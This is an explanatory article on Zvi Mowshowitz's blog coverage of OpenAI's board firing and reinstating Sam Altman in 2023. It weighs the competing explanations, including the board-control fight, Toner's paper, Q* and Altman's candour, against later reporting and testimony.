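# Zvi Mowshowitz on the OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman's return

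## The firing, the return and the posts about them

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. The directors gave almost no reasons at the time, so outsiders had to work out what had happened from leaks and public statements. A law firm's investigation, a sworn deposition and a trial have since added a good deal of evidence.

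The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published one of the earliest and most cited reconstructions of the OpenAI board crisis. His blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is best known for its very long weekly roundups of AI news. He is enthusiastic about everyday AI products but seriously fears existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This fear shapes his practical advice. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he told people worried about extinction that they could reasonably take a safety job at an AI lab, provided they had first judged the lab's safety work to be legitimate.

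### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that all of humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work better than people. In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI put that benefit above profit. It also promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it.

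Research at this scale cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit to take money from investors. The company capped their returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became by far the largest investor, with commitments of about $13 billion. OpenAI warned all its investors that they might never make any money.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. US state attorneys general supervise charities, but investors could neither choose nor remove the directors, who picked their own successors. Mowshowitz describes a board of this kind as answerable to no one, because whoever has a majority at a single meeting controls the whole organisation. He also thinks the board had few real powers. It could hire or fire the chief executive and choose new directors, which left it few options between doing nothing and starting a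 crisis. Altman, who held no equity in the company, often cited the board as a check on him. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux* (2025) that Altman repeatedly said in public that the board could fire him and that this was important.

The board once had nine members. Three left during 2023 and nobody replaced them, so by November there were six, referred to here as the "old board". Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was president of the company and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had joined in 2021, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes. Since he could count on his own vote and Brockman's, all four other directors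 had to agree.

### From the firing to the new board

On 17 November four members of OpenAI's board fired Altman. They told him by video call, with Brockman absent, and then announced the decision. They wrote that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and no longer had confidence in his leadership. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay on as president, and he resigned the same day.

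By Saturday 18 November, the two sides were discussing Altman's return. Accounts differ on who started the talks. Altman told The Verge that the idea was not his, and that some of the directors called him on Saturday morning to ask whether he would consider coming back. Mowshowitz reported this in *OpenAI: Altman Returns* (2023), adding that readers could believe it or not. *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal* (2026) quotes a later New Yorker account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which Altman flew home to San Francisco on Friday, the day he was fired, and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Altman said his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

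The talks failed on Sunday 19 November. That night the board replaced Murati, who had sided with Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear was its third choice, after the investor Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. Mowshowitz later noted that Altman had used the move as a threat without committing to it.

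On Monday 20 November OpenAI's staff published the employee letter. Its signatories accused the old board of undermining the company's mission and of being unable to oversee OpenAI competently. They wrote that they might resign and join the new Microsoft group unless all the directors stepped down, appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had promised all of them a place in the group. They also alleged that the board had told OpenAI's managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public that morning. Within a day, more than 700 of some 770 employees had signed. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

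Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, three days after voting to fire Altman. He wrote on Twitter that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI. After he changed sides, only three directors still supported the decision.

Shear was meanwhile asking the board for a full explanation, which he did not get. He threatened to leave unless he got one, and Mowshowitz gives that threat much of the credit for the compromise that followed. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat.

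The handover took another week. On 28 November, Fortune's Lila MacLellan was already treating the three as OpenAI's directors and criticised the choice in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023). OpenAI made the change official the next day, and Toner formally resigned. Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that a committee of directors would oversee a review of the events. Shear's brief tenure was over, Murati was chief technology officer again, and Brockman was back at work.

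### The posts

Mowshowitz calls the episode the Battle of the Board. He has written nine main posts about it, most with titles that begin with "OpenAI:".

- *Facts from a Weekend* (20 November 2023). He compiled this record of statements and press reports while the outcome was still open, because the story was changing by the hour.
- *The Battle of the Board* (22 November 2023). The overnight agreement to reinstate Altman prompted his first attempt at an explanation.
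- *Altman Returns* (end of November 2023). The three-member board took its seats, and he collected the official statements by Altman, Taylor, Summers and Toner with his comments on each.
- *Leaks Confirm the Story* (December 2023). Several newspapers and magazines had published new inside accounts, among them a Washington Post report that senior OpenAI leaders had brought the board complaints about Altman before the firing.
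- *The Board Expands* (March 2024). The law firm WilmerHale had finished the review that the three-member board commissioned, and OpenAI declared that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for the company. In a second notice on 8 March, OpenAI (2024) named Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo as new directors and put Altman back on the board, which made seven in all.
- *Helen Toner Speaks* (30 May 2024). Toner had given a podcast interview, her first extensive remarks on the firing, in which, as Fortune (2024) reported, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty.
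- *Battle of the Board Redux* (March 2025). The Wall Street Journal had printed a long account of the firing by its reporter Keach Hagey, which he judged the best researched so far.
- *The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (4 November 2025). The news site The Information had reported on Sutskever's deposition, which he gave under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.
- *A History and a Proposal* (April 2026). Farrow and Marantz had published their New Yorker article, some 18,000 words on Altman's trustworthiness, with the firing as its opening.

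He also touched on the subject in other posts, such as *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), written when Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike left the company six months after the firing.

From the fourth post on, Mowshowitz is partly assessing his own earlier writing. He wrote in 2025 that the leaks of December 2023 had confirmed most of his first account, and that anonymous sources had since told him it was "centrally true". Readers can check what he wrote in the first week against the newspaper reports and the deposition, but they cannot check the anonymous sources.

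### What the public knew on 22 November 2023

When Mowshowitz published *The Battle of the Board*, the directors' only substantive public statement was the one about candour. They had given a few examples in private, but he thought these were so weak that the board would have done better to say nothing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff in a memo on 18 November that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices.

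The Atlantic published a long report by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel on tensions inside OpenAI. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a short note on that report, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought it strongly supported the theory that the company was split between people who wanted to get products to market and people who wanted to approach AGI more cautiously. Then, on 21 November, The New York Times reported that the directors had been feuding for more than a year, and that the board had shrunk to six because they could not agree on whom to appoint to the empty seats. Its reporters had seen an email in which Altman said he had reprimanded Toner over a paper she had co-written, and had learned that senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed removing her from the board. They also reported that the researchers who later founded the rival lab Anthropic had first asked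 the board to push Altman out, and failed. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison called the Times article the first reporting he had seen with even "a glimmer of an explanation", although he had praised the Atlantic report two days earlier.

Reporters had also written about Altman's outside projects. He was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars in the Middle East for a company that would make AI chips, and he was planning a second company to build an AI device.

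The quarrel with Toner, the deadlock over vacant seats and the side ventures had all been reported before Mowshowitz wrote, but the links he drew between them were largely his own. No published source had established that the quarrel drove the directors to act in November, or that Altman would have remade the rest of the board once Toner was gone. Mowshowitz inferred both, writing that Altman's move against Toner "likely" played a part and that Altman would "presumably" have tried to reshape the board further. He guessed McCauley's views from her associates on the board. Near the top of the post, he warned that "we do not know what motivated the board".

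Some of the evidence that later mattered most was not yet public. Most readers learned of the Reuters report on Q*, an internal research project, only after the post was up; Hetzner (2023) relayed it on 23 November in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. In the week of the firing, people outside OpenAI knew Murati as the interim chief executive who had signed the employee letter, and Sutskever as the director who had changed his mind. In March 2024 The New York Times named them both as major sources of the board's information about Altman, which, as Mowshowitz noted, Murati strongly denied. Toner disclosed in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. In 2025 Hagey's article, as Mowshowitz summarised it, added that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged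 lies and other misconduct by Altman, largely backed up by screenshots from Murati. In the deposition reported in November 2025, Sutskever confirmed under oath that Murati had told him of at least one of the incidents in his 52-page memo against Altman.

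## A fight for control of the board, and the dispute over Helen Toner's paper

Mowshowitz thinks the firing was the climax of a fight over who would control OpenAI's board. In *The Battle of the Board* he argues that the directors were in a weak position, because their one real power was dismissal, and using it would do so much damage that a confident chief executive could bet they wouldn't. By his account, Altman did not yet have a board that agreed with him, but he had made himself harder to dismiss. He had spent years hiring people who were loyal to him and wanted to ship products quickly, and he had made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, which gave him somewhere to take the staff if he lost his job.

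Mowshowitz believes Altman wants AGI to be safe and sincerely thinks his own way is best for everyone. But he also thinks Altman had wanted full personal control of OpenAI from the beginning, and that the three outside directors stood in his way. D'Angelo had said the whole point was to stop OpenAI from becoming a big technology company. When Toner published a paper in October 2023 that angered him, Altman saw an opening to get her off the board. With her gone, he could have chosen the people who supervised him. On this reading, the other directors could either fire Altman while Sutskever was willing to help or watch him turn OpenAI into what Mowshowitz calls "a personal empire".

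The negotiations after the firing fit this explanation. Both sides would accept Altman's return on the right terms, and they argued about who would sit on the board. Mowshowitz observed that each side was credibly willing to let OpenAI collapse rather than give the other control. He thinks that when Toner made her much-criticised remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, she meant that an OpenAI wholly under Altman's control might serve the mission worse than no OpenAI at all. Still, the negotiations are only modest evidence of the directors' motives, because any settlement after the firing would have depended on who sat on the board, whatever their reasons for firing Altman.

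### The votes

Mowshowitz counts five of the nine directors at the start of 2023 as loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever. These must be Altman himself, Brockman, and the three directors who left that year, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd. After those three left, Altman and Brockman were on one side and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo on the other, with Sutskever in between. The table shows how the numbers changed, assuming that a majority of serving directors decides.

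| Board | Votes needed | Altman's side without Sutskever | Altman's side with Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, early 2023 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Six directors, November 2023 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Five directors, if Toner left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Seven directors, after two appointments friendly to Altman | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With six directors, neither side could fill the empty seats over the other's objection. Removing Toner would have left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever with three of the five remaining seats, enough to appoint a new director. Altman could then have made this majority permanent by appointing people who agreed with him, and after two such appointments he would no longer have needed Sutskever. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this argument in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on 22 November, adding that the two sides had never agreed on new directors because both understood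 this.

The departures helped Altman's opponents too. In the deposition that Mowshowitz covered in 2025, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but that it had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman.

It is less clear how Altman could have removed Toner. Two readers who looked in OpenAI's bylaws that November found no rule on tied votes. If removing a director took a majority of the six, as firing Altman did, he needed four votes and could hope for only his own, Brockman's and Sutskever's. He would also have needed McCauley's or D'Angelo's vote, or a resignation. This is an inference, and it is wrong if Toner had to abstain on her own removal, because three votes out of five would then have been enough. But it would explain why McCauley's opinion mattered so much later. If Sutskever believed that McCauley had turned against Toner,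 he could count McCauley, Altman, Brockman and himself as a majority.

One reader asked why the directors had been in such a hurry. With Sutskever secretly on their side, they had four votes to two and could have refused to remove Toner. Gwern answered that Altman would never have forced a vote he might lose. He would have pressed Toner to resign for the good of the company, and pressured D'Angelo and McCauley until one of them gave way. In Gwern's view, a formal vote to protect Toner would have shown Altman that the others now regarded him as an enemy, and Sutskever would have exposed himself by voting for her. Another reader thought that a tie between three people who ran OpenAI and three outsiders with other jobs could not last. Sutskever's change of sides three days after the firing supports this view, since it shows that the directors' majority, though real, was fragile.

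The weakest part of Mowshowitz's version is the long plan he attributes to Altman. A chief executive who had sought control from the beginning would hardly have let three allies leave the board without replacing them while he still had a majority. Mowshowitz made this point himself in 2025, calling the failure to replace them an epic level of incompetence. Gwern's version avoids this problem because in it Altman set up the board's powers in good faith. He changed his mind only after OpenAI became a huge success, when he came to believe just as sincerely that the mission required him to be in charge. This would also explain why the directors were slow to suspect him.

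### "Decoding Intentions"

The paper that started the quarrel is mostly about international security. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University where Toner worked, published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Their answer was the costly signal: a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to follow through. They described four ways to send one:

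- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test AI models, so that backing down is embarrassing.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, for example when a country agrees to continuing checks on its AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** also come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily is one example.

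The three case studies cover military AI, governments' promises to build human rights and privacy into AI, and companies that develop large language models. OpenAI appears in the third, and the executive summary does not mention the company by name.

In that case study Toner and her co-authors compared two attempts by companies to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks, with GPT-4. Researchers liked it, but Toner and her co-authors thought it had done less to persuade anyone else, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They acknowledged that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key preview, and that customers were already using the model behind it. But rivals had rushed to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed up its product reviews. Toner and her co-authors thought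 this looked very like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. They also noted criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who label its data, and how easily users got round its safety controls.

Their other example was Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. They classed the revenue Anthropic lost to the delay as an installment cost and argued that it made the company's commitment to safety more credible. By waiting, they wrote, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

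Altman was angry, and in the email that The New York Times later saw, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. He wrote that the paper was dangerous to the company, especially because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. Toner had defended the paper as academic work, but Altman wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

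Mowshowitz found this hard to take seriously. He thought it obvious that Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to signal safety, and that ChatGPT had started a race. The paper was so obscure that he could not remember whether he had ever seen it, and he called it "a trifle". He doubted that Altman believed it mattered much, and he thought the investigation had nothing to do with its contents. That last claim goes slightly too far, because the sentence on copyright touches on OpenAI's training data. A company under investigation might well dislike seeing that sentence under a director's name, although Toner and her co-authors were only listing complaints that others had made.

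Mowshowitz objected even to the reprimand, because he thought a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission had to tolerate open disagreement. He considered the attempt to remove Toner far more serious and called it a smoking gun, though he admitted he could see why the directors did not expect others to agree. The less the paper mattered, the more likely it was that Altman was using it as a pretext, but Mowshowitz wrote only that the drama was "potentially manufactured". To support the suspicion, he said Altman had once used a manufactured crisis at Reddit to make others give up power. A reader who looked into this reported finding only that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, had praised Altman's value to its board.

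The Wall Street Journal's reporting at the time suggests another motive for trying to remove Toner. It reported that OpenAI executives had discussed her in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, and were worried about the company's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. If those worries were behind the attempt to remove her, the paper was still a pretext, but her opponents may have been thinking more about the company's reputation than about Altman's power.

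### What Altman told Sutskever

In November 2023 Mowshowitz accused Altman of using a trivial paper to get rid of a director. He did not yet claim that Altman had lied to do it. That accusation became public in December, when The New Yorker reported that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors compared these conversations, some concluded that he had falsely presented them as supporting her removal. One person familiar with the board's discussions said this kind of thing had been going on for years. Another, familiar with Altman's view, said he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

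On 9 December The New York Times reported that, according to several people, Altman had said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Altman denied saying so. In *Leaks Confirm the Story* Mowshowitz thought it clear that Altman had given directors false impressions in private, but left open whether he had lied outright or chosen words that were literally true. Mowshowitz took "ham-fisted" to be a powerful man's way of saying he had been caught doing one or the other. That is a guess about how powerful people talk, and the word would fit a clumsy but truthful campaign just as well. The remark does show that Altman's own side accepted that he had tried to remove a director.

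When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, he wrote that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI, and that he "should have handled that situation with more grace and care". Mowshowitz quoted the statement in *The Board Expands* and called it a gracious non-apology that "kind of gives the game away". He found it implausible that the quarrel with Toner had not been an important factor in the firing. The statement is evidence that there was a quarrel and that Altman took it seriously. But Altman did not name Toner, and wrote nothing about what he had told the other directors. He also presented his concern about her as real, which weakens the idea that he had invented a crisis. Mowshowitz's answer was that Altman's real objection to Toner was presumably something other than the paper.

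Two months later Toner made the accusation under her own name. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted her as saying that after the paper appeared Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. She also said that the directors were already "talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". This fits poorly with the simplest form of Mowshowitz's theory, in which the directors fired Altman in response to his attack. By Toner's account, the attempt to remove her gave them one more reason to do something they were already considering, though it may still have determined when they acted. The long deliberation puzzled Mowshowitz because it had given the directors weeks to prepare.

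Keach Hagey's 2025 Wall Street Journal article gave the fullest version. As Mowshowitz summarised it, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, and McCauley had said no such thing. Hagey described this as the most egregious of Altman's lies. Until her article, it had not been clear which director Altman had allegedly misled, and one close reader of the earlier leaks had guessed D'Angelo. Hagey's account, based on interviews with dozens of insiders, does not begin with Toner's paper either. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, a summary of her reporting, traces the trouble to the summer of 2023, when a director learned by chance about irregularities in OpenAI's startup fund.

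Toner repeated part of her account in a video deposition that the court heard in 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her reasons for the firing: Altman's record on honesty, his resistance to oversight, two senior managers' concerns about how he ran the company, and "his manipulation of board processes". The last item probably covers the attempt to remove her, but in the transcript it could be one of the managers' complaints.

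Only three people can know at first hand whether the story about McCauley is true: Altman, who denies saying it; Sutskever, who would have heard it; and McCauley, who knows what she thought. Toner was not the person Altman was talking to. The passages of Sutskever's deposition that Mowshowitz quotes describe Altman setting executives against one another, and do not mention McCauley. The newspaper accounts agree closely, but they may rest on the same few directors, who had an interest in defending their decision. Even so, several people gave the Times the same account within weeks of the firing, and Altman's side has never disputed that he lobbied directors privately against Toner. He probably did mislead at least one of them about what another thought, though his exact words are harder to establish.

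### Whether the directors had to fire him

Mowshowitz thought the lie about McCauley would have been enough on its own to justify removing Altman. In *The Board Expands*, he argued that a chief executive who lies to directors about each other to control the board must go, "full stop". He reasoned that a board can supervise a chief executive only if its members can trust what they hear from him and about one another. In his view, one who deceives them to change who sits on the board is attacking the only body that could hold him to account. Readers have challenged both this argument and the version of events it depends on.

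Some readers sided with Altman about the paper. One could not imagine any company or charity board tolerating a member who criticised the organisation in public, and argued that Toner should have made her criticisms in the boardroom, where she had a rare seat. Others disagreed. The head of a nonprofit whose fiscal sponsor had Mowshowitz on its board wrote that it would be crazy to threaten him for voicing concerns in public. Another reader pointed out that if researchers may not criticise an organisation they help to govern, nobody will believe their praise of it. Toner later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might take the paper, so Altman did have some grounds for complaint. Those grounds would justify raising the matter with the whole board, but Mowshowitz's case rests on what Altman did in private.

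Others doubted the evidence. Mowshowitz's first account relied heavily on a single New York Times article, and one reader complained that its reporters had only implied that Toner's paper set off the firing. The reader also distrusted one of the reporters because of an earlier article about the blogger Scott Alexander. Mowshowitz shared that distrust, and in December he warned his readers to be wary of the reporter's claims. The objection was fair at the time. Later reporting and Toner's interview confirmed that Altman tried to remove her, but not that this was why the directors fired him.

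Several readers thought the board had other options. With four votes, the directors could have filled the empty seats with people they trusted and left Altman in his job. Someone replied that this would have amounted to a vote of no confidence and that Altman would have fought it from inside the company, but still thought the idea worth working through. The four could also have called a full meeting, told Altman what they were considering and asked him to respond. One reader thought they avoided this because they feared he would change one of their minds. Toner confirmed something close to that in 2024, saying the directors expected Altman to go to war with them if he got any hint of their plans. The next five days showed that the fear was reasonable, but it does not explain why they never asked him directly about McCauley after the vote, when secrecy no longer protected them.

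The remaining objection is that the offence deserved a reprimand rather than dismissal. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, thought the problems were not serious enough to fire Altman over, though he did not find the decision unreasonable. WilmerHale's review similarly found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". When Mowshowitz asked AI models in 2024, they answered that the board should consider firing Altman, but that a reprimand and new rules might be enough. A year later he gave Hagey's article to Claude 3.7, which called the firing justified and necessary. One of his readers said that a model would probably say yes to any question asked that way.

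A reprimand works only if the board can check whether the chief executive has changed. Toner said that Altman was the directors' main source of information about the company, and that they were already trying to improve how they oversaw him when the autumn's complaints arrived. If he had lied about McCauley, they would have had to rely on him to tell them whether he was following any new rules. That is a strong reason to dismiss him, but it does not fully support Mowshowitz's claim in *Battle of the Board Redux* that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what had happened. They could also have been telling the truth and been free to keep or dismiss him, in which case a careful board might have put the question to Altman before it voted.

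## Was the firing about safety, Q* or Altman's conduct?

The quarrel over Toner's seat may explain when the directors acted, but by her account they were already discussing whether to fire Altman. Observers have offered three explanations for why they were considering it. One is that directors who feared AI, some with ties to effective altruism, wanted to stop or slow the company. Another is that a research breakthrough called Q* alarmed them. The third is that the directors lost trust in Altman because he had misled them and set his executives against one another. Firing him took four votes, so a good explanation has to cover Sutskever and D'Angelo as well as Toner and McCauley, though the four may have had different motives.

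### AI risk and effective altruism

Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. He reportedly believed that AGI might be close and that Altman was moving too fast. Toner advocated government action against existential risk. She made her remark about OpenAI's destruction when executives warned the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever remembered her saying it "even more directly than that".

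Sutskever also said that on the weekend after the firing, either Toner or Anthropic proposed that the companies merge and that Anthropic take over the leadership. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he said the other directors were much more supportive, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. OpenAI's lawyer went through the personal connections with him. Toner had been at Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, had been associated with it too. Someone who already suspected the directors could see this as a plan to hand OpenAI to a more cautious rival.

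The timing counts against such a plan, because the talks began after the directors had fired Altman and needed someone to run the company. Sutskever said the talks were extremely brief. Toner says his version is untrue and that the talks had nothing to do with the rest of the events. The directors' choices of chief executive also don't suggest that they were trying to halt AI research. Shear, whose dedication to AI safety Altman later praised, was only their third choice to replace Murati.

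When Toner resigned, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Mowshowitz reprinted her statement in *Altman Returns*. Toner had an obvious interest in saying this, but Murati, who had opposed the firing, also said it had nothing to do with safety, according to Mowshowitz's account of an interview in The Verge. Shear said the directors had not acted over any specific safety dispute, and WilmerHale later came to a similar conclusion. However, Toner denied only a desire to slow the work, and a director can accept the speed of the research and still think that dangerous technology makes an honest chief executive more important.

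In *Battle of the Board Redux*, Mowshowitz calls the safety explanation a "false narrative" that Altman's allies spread by exploiting effective altruism's bad reputation. Hagey's article opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel told Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and convinced half the company. Mowshowitz worried that many readers would take this as the cause of the firing and stop reading before the findings that contradict it. He thinks safety politics did matter in one way, because stories like Thiel's made Altman and his allies paranoid, and this led Altman to move against Toner. That is a guess about Altman's state of mind, but it fits earlier reports that OpenAI executives were worried about the company's links to effective altruism.

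### Q*

If the directors had just learned of something dangerous and expected Altman to rush it to market, that would explain why they acted within days and avoided giving their reasons in public.

The story came from Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two people told the agency that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The article's claim about the firing was more modest than its headline. In The Japan Times' (2023) version, the letter was one factor in a longer list of grievances, which included concerns about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. The Jerusalem Post's version adds that Reuters could not review a copy of the letter.

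One of the sources said Q* could solve certain mathematical problems given enough computing power, though only at grade-school level. Researchers were excited because the chatbots of the time produced plausible text, while a mathematical problem usually has one right answer. A system that found such answers reliably might be starting to reason. Hetzner pointed to Altman's remark, the day before his firing, that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Altman did not name the project.

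Other sources contradicted the report almost at once. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Two people familiar with the board's thinking also told The Messenger that the board had never received the letter, and added that it was not clear anyone had written one. The Messenger's story appears on AllSides as *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). Accounts of Murati's message to staff also differed. Reuters's source said she had acknowledged both the project and the letter, while an OpenAI spokesperson said she had only told employees what the press reports were about. All the sources on the letter were anonymous, and researchers could have written one that never reached the directors.

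The project was real. Two people who knew of it told The Atlantic that OpenAI was applying the algorithm to mathematics, but they doubted that it was a breakthrough to fear. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* reported that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Q* simply continued existing work. Press reports in 2024 said that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and that it led to o1, the "reasoning" model released that September. So the researchers who were excited about it were right that it mattered, but this is not evidence that it worried the board.

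Mowshowitz wrote in *Altman Returns* that he did "not believe Q* played a substantive role in events". He gave no argument, but later evidence supports him. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so his doubts began before any discovery in the autumn of 2023. In testimony for the trial, Toner based her reasons for removing Altman on honesty and oversight and did not mention a breakthrough. Q* may have added to someone's unease, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote.

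### What Altman's executives told the directors

The remaining explanation is that the directors came to believe Altman often did not tell them the truth. This explanation does not depend on their views about AI. Each incident might look minor, which would also explain why they found it so hard to defend their decision. Mowshowitz made this point in *The Battle of the Board*, writing that people who hear ten examples often judge the case by the weakest one instead of adding them up.

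In *The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz quotes the first detailed account of where the complaints came from, a March 2024 New York Times article. In October 2023, Murati reportedly told some of the directors about what some people considered Altman's playbook, which was to charm people by telling them what they wanted to hear, then undermine their credibility if they still resisted or took too long to decide. She had already sent him a private memo about her concerns. Sutskever raised similar concerns around the same time, and some directors feared that both would leave.

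Murati accused the old board of making her a scapegoat. She said that she had never approached it to give feedback about Altman, and that when individual directors asked her, she told them only what Altman already knew. The Decoder (2024) also reported her statement that she had fought the board's actions "aggressively". Mowshowitz eventually decided that the Times report and her denial could both be literally true. Sutskever's deposition makes that easier to believe, because he was himself a director and said he got most or all of his screenshots from her. She could have supplied much of the evidence without approaching the board as a body. But Sutskever recalled that the material included texts between Altman and Brockman, which goes beyond what "feedback" suggests.

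At the time, Mowshowitz doubted that these complaints were the main cause. He argued that a board afraid of losing Murati and Sutskever would not solve the problem by firing Altman, because it would then lose Brockman and many others. He thought the complaints might explain the timing of the firing. He also found it conspicuous that the Times article did not mention AI safety, effective altruism or Altman's attempt to change the board.

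Hagey's article, a year later, described specific incidents. Several involved the safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review models before release. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Altman said this board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India, using its early chatbot Sydney, without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. Mowshowitz considered this serious because records of Sydney's behaviour had entered the data used to train later models, and he thought the effects could be permanent.

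Altman's ownership of the startup fund, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts at $175 million, was another grievance. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. Other complaints were about management. Brockman reported to Murati but went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she complained, Altman brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. He had also promised both Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki that they could direct OpenAI's research, and the company lost months of work because of the confusion.

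The missed approvals matter here mainly because Altman allegedly misreported them. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". According to Lopatto, who followed the trial for The Verge, she also described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Skipping a review may therefore have made little difference to a model's safety, but the directors had few other ways to find out whether OpenAI was following its own rules.

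### Sutskever's memo

In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had talked to the outside directors about Altman, and that D'Angelo, or possibly all three of them, then asked him for supporting screenshots. In response he wrote the 52-page memo, which begins by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against one another. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination". He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a form that would disappear, because he was worried about leaks. He believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever also wrote a similar document about Brockman.

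OpenAI's lawyer then showed how little of the memo Sutskever had checked. The memo claimed that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Another section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, had said about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the review had taken place. He had suggested other people for the directors to interview, but he did not recall discussing this with them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience.

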